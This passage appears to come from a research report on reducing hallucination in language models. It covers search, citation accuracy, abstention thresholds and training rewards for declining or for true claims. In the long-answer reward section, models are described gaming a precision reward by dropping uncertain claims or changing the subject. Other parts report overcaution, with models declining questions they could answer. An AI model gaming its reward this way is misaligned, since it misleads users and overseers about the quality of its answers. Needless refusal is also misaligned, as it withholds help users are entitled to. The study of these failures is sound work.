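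Results on SimpleQA also suggest a large effect. Without search, o3 got about half of the questions wrong. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-5 with thinking and web search reached 95.1%, so it got at most about 5% wrong. The test's own answers are faulty for about 3% of the questions, which leaves little room for improvement. GPT-5 is newer than o3, but better memory alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

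Models that searched more did not reliably give better answers. o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 both averaged 4.66 searches per question, but o4-mini got 26.6% of the questions wrong and Claude got 8.1% wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the most correct answers with fewer searches than most of the other models. These comparisons are between models, so any one model might still do better if it searched more.

### Do the citations exist?

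A research report may have a hundred links, and few readers will open them all. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether such links work. They checked about 23,000 links from ten systems, each of which had answered 100 research queries. They counted a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had an old copy of the page, and as hallucinated if it didn't.

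The table shows five of the ten systems. The last column is calculated from the published numbers.

| System | Links per query | Stale (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated links per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113 | 5.2 | 13.3 | 15 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 4 | 0 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
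| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

Overall, 10.7% of the research agents' links were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for models that made a simple search. But the comparison included only two research agents, and Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than any of OpenAI's four simpler systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has actually visited, while Gemini's may blend addresses from several pages into one that looks plausible. They can't confirm either explanation without access to the systems.

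Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as hallucinated. This error probably doesn't explain the difference between the two Gemini systems, unless the research agent cites obscure pages much more often.

Models that gave more links did not give more reliable ones. On questions from experts in 32 fields, GPT-5.1 averaged 46 links per question, and 8.5% of them were dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 28, with 9.4% dead, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 11, with 4.2% dead. Claude's rate of dead links ranged across fields from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine.

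Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. When the team let the three models test their own links and replace the broken ones, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for each model. Most of the rest worked, but the tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of them, often because the site blocked automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool less well and kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds.

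### Do the citations support the text?

*ReportBench* (2025) found that research agents' reports sometimes cite sources that don't exist, and sometimes cite real sources but make statements that differ from their content. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system that counts bus passengers from video and cited a web address that doesn't exist.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) counted the two failures separately in biomedical answers from agents. Only about 35 of 4,863 citations, or 0.7%, had a made-up identifier. But an automated judge found that 15.9% of the real citations did not support the claim they accompanied. If $f$ is the share of citations that are fabricated and $u$ is the share of real ones that fail to support the text, the share that a reader can rely on is

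$$(1-f)(1-u)$$

With $f = 0.7\%$ and $u = 15.9\%$, that is 83.5%. Removing every fabricated identifier would raise it only to 84.1%.

GLM-5.1 was an exception, with about 15% of its identifiers fabricated. Many of the fabricated identifiers were clinical trial registration numbers, which it produced "based on training knowledge", just as the date in the *Sopranos* example was filled in from memory. The model had access to a search tool, but that doesn't guarantee that everything in its answer came from a search.

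Fan and colleagues set a harder test with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming. Another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the prompts required citations for factual claims. For all but the programming questions, a judge model split the answers into claims, opened the cited sources and read the relevant parts in full. A claim counted as hallucinated if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. In one example, a model described SimpleQA as a test that includes time-sensitive knowledge. It cited the right paper, but that paper says the answers should not change over time.

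With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 30%, the lowest of any system in the test, compared with about 60% without it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. Turning on thinking reduced hallucinations, but more thinking did not always reduce them further. Hallucination rates also rose later in the conversations, as models built on their earlier mistakes.

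These rates are approximate. The judge agreed with people 88% of the time on whether a source supports a claim, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The comparison used only ten responses about research papers, so the judge may be better or worse on law and medicine.

### Does search remove fabrication or move it?

With search, Claude Opus 4.5's total fabrication rate halved, even though the count included bad citations, so search did not simply move fabrication from facts to citations. The follow-up questions depended on earlier answers, so the conversations with and without search were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain a 30-point drop. Together with the FACTS and SimpleQA results, this is good evidence that search prevents many fabricated claims.

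The evidence for a shift comes from the errors that remain. In *OpenBioRQ*, citations that didn't support the claim outnumbered fabricated ones by about 20 to 1, and Fan and colleagues found that unsupported content was still common with search. But neither study tracked how individual claims changed when search was added. Some of the unsupported claims may have replaced worse fabrications, and the model may have made others only because it had a page to cite.

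An unsupported claim may still be true, like the misgrounded legal answers described earlier. These audits count it as a failure, though it is usually a smaller problem than a false claim. A false claim with a real citation can be harder to detect than one with no citation, because the reader has to open the source and find the relevant passage. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should make this easier by linking every key claim to specific evidence.

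There is less evidence about whether errors also move into inferences, because tests with supplied documents tend to avoid inference. Vectara's prompt forbids it, and FACTS Grounding leaves out tasks that need mathematical or logical reasoning. In *HalluWorld*, described earlier, thinking reduced Claude's reading errors but raised its prediction errors. That is some evidence for a shift, though it comes from thinking rather than search.

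Citation checks also work poorly for claims that a model infers from its sources. One FACTS search question requires adding the birth years of three boxers at the 1960 Olympics. A model could cite a correct page for each boxer and still add the years incorrectly, and none of the pages would contain the total.

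## What raises accuracy without adding fabrication?

Better documents and more searches give a model more facts, but it still has to decline to answer when it doesn't have enough of them. A user can influence whether it declines only through the prompt. A company that builds on a finished model can also filter its answers, and a developer can retrain the model. Most of these remedies lose some right answers while preventing wrong ones, so the number of right answers lost matters as much as the number of fabrications prevented.

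### Permission to decline

The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt that it may answer "I don't know". With a small model, this can remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. In *Honest AI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B questions from CRAG, first with a bare prompt and then with detailed instructions that included when to reply "i don't know". On 100 film questions without retrieval, the instructions cut right answers from 54 to 26 and wrong ones only from 46 to 41. On finance questions, right answers fell from 31 to 10 and wrong ones from 69 to 41. The instructions also set the answer format, so permission to decline may not explain all of the lost right answers.

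A stricter instruction is to answer only from the supplied passages. This works well if the passages cover the questions, but it made Fasolino's small model decline every question when the passages were off topic.

### The answering threshold

A prompt can also state what a mistake costs, and the model can then work out when an answer is worth the risk. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and declining earns nothing, the break-even chance of being right is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, as before. If declining earns $r$ points instead, an answer with probability $p$ of being right is worth giving when

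$$p - \lambda(1-p) > r, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{\lambda + r}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 4$ and no reward for declining, for example, the threshold is 80%. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answers to 50 questions and 60% sure of its answers to another 50, and its confidence is accurate. If it answers all 100, it gets 75 right and 25 wrong and scores 75 − 100 = −25. If it answers only the first 50, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong and scores 45 − 20 = 25. Following the rule removes 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

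Different point schemes can set the same threshold. One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 70%. Keeping 1 point for a right answer but giving 0 for declining and −2.33 for a wrong answer has the same effect. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold because a single model could then suit both a quiz player and a doctor. Without a stated threshold, a model has to use the same level of caution for everyone.

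### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Most of the evidence suggests that models are poor at taking a stated penalty for wrong answers into account. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with penalties of up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions that they mostly got wrong. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide made almost no difference.

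Four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that declines every question, as Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Models can also be too cautious. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), cited by Moon, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. The questions had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and GPT-4o should have answered all of them.

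Moon's own experiment separated the effect of the stated threshold from the effect of the surrounding wording, using 12 versions of four small open models and 500 trivia questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions. With general permission to abstain and no threshold, they declined 55%. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the stated rule raised the abstention rate to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than a percentage point. Without the line, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold. Some of them answered questions at a strict threshold that they had declined at a lenient one, which should not happen if their confidence stayed the same.

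One possible explanation is that the models could not accurately estimate how likely their answers were to be correct. Moon tested this by showing each model one of its own answers, stating the probability that it was correct, and asking whether to give the answer or abstain. The models scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, so they mostly failed to apply the rule even when given the probability.

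The flagship models of autumn 2026 may do better. Gemini 4 Argon had a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, where the prompt told it to answer only if confident but stated no penalty for wrong answers.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply the rule, a program can. The model answers every question and rates its confidence, and the program withholds any answer whose rating is below the threshold.

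Wang and colleagues tried this on Humanity's Last Exam. Averaged over penalties of 10 or more, it raised GPT-5 mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, but none reached zero, the score for declining every question, because they were overconfident. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 points on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often gauge their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. That seems too generous to the models on this test.

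Moon corrected for the models' overconfidence by using an answer key to convert their self-ratings into realistic probabilities. When the models had to answer everything, they got about 47% right and 53% wrong. With an external threshold of 50%, they got about 32% right and 14% wrong and declined the rest. This kept far more correct answers than the "I abstain" line, which left only about 6% right and 1% wrong.

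However, the correction has to be fitted on questions similar to those it will be used on. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, at a threshold of 75% the filtered answers scored worse than declining every question. A company that calibrates a filter on easy questions could therefore overestimate how well it works on hard ones.

### Adding a check on the documents

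With retrieval, a filter can also use the retrieved text. Joren and colleagues' filter combined the model's confidence with a label for whether that text was enough to answer the question.

They obtained the confidence in two ways. The open model Gemma wrote 20 answers to each question and then judged several times whether they were right. For commercial models, where that many requests would be expensive, the prompt asked for the two likeliest answers and their probabilities. A separate grading model, FLAMe, labelled the text. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then learned from past answers how much weight to give each signal:

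$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 x + b_2 z)}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's confidence, $z$ is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if not, and the $b$ terms are the learned weights. Suppose the weights are $b_0 = -2$, $b_1 = 3$ and $b_2 = 1$. An answer with a confidence of 0.6 then has a 69% chance of being right if the text is sufficient and a 45% chance if it isn't. A program with a threshold of 50% would show the first answer and withhold the second, even though both have the same confidence.

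Joren and colleagues compared this filter with one that used confidence alone, keeping the number of attempted questions the same. On HotPotQA, this filter raised the share of attempted answers that were right by over 10% for Gemma 27B at the highest-accuracy settings, where only the safest answers get through. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was over 5% when the model answered about 70% of the questions.

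On Musique, the label did not help predict Gemma's errors, and the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy there, 18.4%. When nearly every answer is wrong, confidence alone provides most of the information needed to predict errors. Gemma's scores with and without sufficient text fit this explanation. On HotPotQA, it was right 64% of the time with sufficient text and 38% without it, so the label helped identify which questions it should decline. On Musique, the figures were 23% and 10%. Gemma usually failed even with sufficient text because it could not link the facts, and a better check on the documents can't fix that.

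### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

A developer can try to make a model more cautious by fine-tuning it on examples that give "I don't know" as the right response. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved text. In one version, they changed the answers to 400 randomly chosen questions to "I don't know". In another, they did the same for 400 questions whose retrieved text was insufficient to answer them.

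| Mistral 7B with retrieval | Musique: correct / declined / wrong (%) | HotPotQA: correct / declined / wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2 |
| Fine-tuned on the true answers only | 31.4 / 0 / 68.6 | 43.4 / 0 / 56.6 |
| 20% "I don't know", random questions | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8 | 41.6 / 0.8 / 57.6 |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient text | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 | 41.2 / 2.0 / 56.8 |

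Training on "I don't know" examples raised abstention only in comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. On Musique, the version trained on these examples declined 2.2 points more often than the version trained on true answers, and its share of correct answers was 8.4 points lower. Compared with the original Mistral, it declined less often, got fewer answers right and got more wrong.

The training examples probably explain much of this. Neither way of choosing the 400 questions depended on whether Mistral could answer them, so the model could learn that "I don't know" is a possible response, but not how to identify the questions it would get wrong. The other 1,600 examples also trained it to give a definite answer, even to questions it might not have been able to answer. Joren and colleagues then kept the version from whichever stage of training gave the most correct answers, which favours guessing.

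The *Honest AI* team chose its training examples by type of question, teaching Llama 2 7B to answer yes-or-no, comparison and false-premise questions and to reply "i don't know" to nearly everything else. This won the team first place for false-premise questions in one task of a competition based on CRAG, but it made the model tend to decline whole categories of questions whether or not it knew the answers. Adding retrieval for film questions then raised accuracy by 2.6 points and hallucination by 1.3, or about 8 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones in 300.

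Choosing examples by the model's own confidence is more promising but fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its corrected confidence exceeded a stated threshold of 50% or 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a more lenient 30%, which it had not seen in training. At 75%, also unseen, it answered 1%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt undid the training, raising the share of questions it answered at 75% to more than 90%. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, which scored above zero at the unseen 75% threshold.

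### Rewards for declining

Reinforcement learning can reward a model according to whether its answers are right. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that training with this reward quickly reduced abstention almost to zero, while a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer preserved some abstention.

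The training compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above their average. If one attempt declines and another is wrong, the two-level reward gives both 0, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The three-level reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so declining ranks above a wrong answer but below a correct one.

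That works only if some attempts are right. *KARL* (2026) found that a fixed three-level reward can make a model decline to answer more and more often while its accuracy falls. If a model has a 5% chance of getting a question right, eight attempts contain no right answer 66% of the time ($0.95^8$). Every such group that includes both wrong answers and refusals pushes the model towards declining, so the model may stop trying before it finds the answer.

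The size of the reward for declining to answer determines how cautious the model becomes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward can cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a large drop in Qwen3-8B's wrong answers with an unusually small loss of right ones. The training rewards an admission of uncertainty more than a wrong answer, and penalizes the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. The easiest way to satisfy both terms is to keep the right answers and replace the wrong ones with "I don't know". On PopQA, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while overall accuracy fell by less than 15% of its original value. If Qwen answered practically every question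 before training, it lost at most about 3 right answers per 100 questions and avoided at least 44 wrong ones.

These rewards fix one level of caution for every user. Training a model to adjust to the penalty in its prompt is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which the model failed to learn different behaviour for different targets, and proposes a fix. Moon similarly reports in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) that one model trained for several penalties responded to them only weakly. Separate models, each trained for a single penalty, did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high.

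### Rewards for true steps

Teaching a model to decline doesn't stop it from inventing a reason for a right answer. Li and Ng therefore reward the reasoning as well. Their method splits the reasoning into sentences, and Vectara's detector compares each sentence with Wikipedia passages about the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is right.

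If a right answer has four sentences of reasoning, and the passages support three and contradict the fourth, the reward is 1 + (3 − 1)/4 = 1.5, compared with 2 if they support all four. Ordinary training would give both answers a reward of 1. The method also discourages false sentences in successful attempts and encourages true ones in failed attempts by reversing the training signal for those sentences.

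However, a fabricated claim that the passages don't mention scores 0. The lung clot in the earlier example would score only a quarter point less than a true sentence. Li and Ng chose the zero to avoid penalizing harmless phrases such as "Wait", but the rule is also lenient on unsupported details.

Three small models were trained on 2,000 factual questions with passages and 8,000 maths problems. The table shows results for two of the models before and after this training. The first two rows measure maths, and the others measure truthfulness.

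| Test (% correct or truthful) | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 65.2 → 89.5 | 77.5 → 86.2 |
| MATH-500, harder problems | 35.7 → 75.5 | 33.1 → 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 38.2 → 58.4 | 26.4 → 41.1 |
| HaluEval, choice of two answers | 48.0 → 83.0 | 36.7 → 67.1 |
| HalluQA, Chinese questions | 39.5 → 52.0 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

Ordinary training on the maths problems would probably have produced much of the improvement in mathematics. But when Li and Ng trained Qwen on the same data with a reward only for final answers, it did worse on both MATH-500 and HaluEval, so the checks on individual steps helped with both. The TruthfulQA results are harder to interpret, because a model can also raise its truthfulness score by saying less.

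### Rewards for long answers

Saying less is a bigger problem when the reward applies to a long answer. Chen and colleagues, the Meta team that compared long answers from R1 and V3, started with a reward for factual precision:

$$\frac{F}{T+1}$$

Here $F$ is the number of true claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. An answer with five claims, all true, earns 5/6, or 0.83. An answer with 50 claims, 40 of them true, earns 40/51, or 0.78, although it contains eight times as many true claims. A model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out uncertain claims.

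A model can also change the subject. In an early experiment, the model's answer to "Who is Leon Wildes?" described him as an immigration attorney about whom few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. That answer would score highly under a reward for precision and detail.

The full reward adds one bonus for the number of true claims and another if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

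| Reward | Precision (%) | True claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
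| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed here, since the number of true claims rose. But the answers became less relevant, and the judge preferred the original model's answers more than half the time. Rewarding detail as well, without relevance, made this worse because the model padded its answers with true but general statements. Chen and colleagues chose the version that rewards precision and relevance as their main model, with no direct weight on detail.

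That version made more true claims and about half as many unsupported ones, without becoming less helpful. Automated graders measured all of this, and the training used a faster version of the fact-checking method used in the final test. The tests covered facts and helpfulness but not mathematics, so they don't show whether the training affects other kinds of reasoning.

### Comparing reasoned answers with direct ones

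Reasoning can also lead a model from a right answer to a wrong one. On TriviaQA, turning on thinking in Qwen3-8B corrected 11.7% of the answers but changed 7.5% from right to wrong, according to *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. In one example, a model without thinking correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

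The remedy, from July 2026, is to train the model on a mix of six attempts with thinking and two without for each question. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, apart from a small bonus for format. If both direct attempts are right but only three of the six reasoned ones are, the average is 0.25, so a wrong reasoned attempt falls 1.25 below it. With only the six reasoned attempts, the average would be 0 and a wrong one would fall 1 below it. The mix therefore discourages reasoning more strongly when it does worse than answering directly.

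Averaged over six sets of factual questions, accuracy rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Their average scores on three mathematics competitions also rose, by 0.5 and 1.5 points respectively. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data raised factual accuracy by only 0.5 and 0.3 points.

But the reward gives "I don't know" the same −1 as a wrong answer, so this training gave the models no incentive to answer "I don't know" on the 70% or more of questions they still failed.

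### Better answers or fewer answers?

A remedy that only makes a model decline more often moves it along the same trade-off between right and wrong answers. To improve the trade-off, a remedy has to produce more right answers and fewer wrong ones from the same number of attempts. The table compares the changes, calculated from the published results. The last column gives the penalties for which each remedy is worthwhile.

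| Remedy and test | Right answers | Wrong answers | Worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with "i don't know", Llama 3 8B, films | −28 | −5 | $\lambda$ > 5.6 |
| "I abstain" line, small open models | −41 | −52 | $\lambda$ > 0.8 |
| External 50% threshold, same models | −15 | −39 | $\lambda$ > 0.4 |
| "I don't know" fine-tuning (insufficient text), Mistral, HotPotQA | −5 | +13 | Never |
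| Reward for admitting uncertainty, Qwen3-8B, PopQA | −3 at most | −44 or more | $\lambda$ > 0.07 at most |
| Reward for precision and relevance, Llama 3.1 8B (claims per answer) | +5.5 | −11.3 | Always |

The external threshold looks better than the "I abstain" line mostly because it let the models answer more questions. When Moon compared the two at the same number of attempts, the threshold was not clearly better at choosing which questions to answer. Both seem to be points on the same trade-off, though the threshold lets the user choose the point.

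Selective generation improves the trade-off when the label for whether the text is sufficient adds information beyond the model's confidence. For Gemini on HotPotQA, a 5-point gain in accuracy on 70 attempted questions means about 3.5 more right answers and 3.5 fewer wrong ones. On Musique, Gemma's filter had no new information, so it could reduce wrong answers only by also losing right ones.

The reward for admitting uncertainty lost very few right answers, but it worked by withholding answers that the model would otherwise have given. Chen and colleagues' reward changed the answers themselves, and Li and Ng's step rewards probably did too, since they also improved results in mathematics, where declining to answer gets no credit. The mixed-mode method raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, but its results include only right answers. Wrong answers fell by the same amount if the models declined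 as often as before, but by less, or not at all, if they declined less often.
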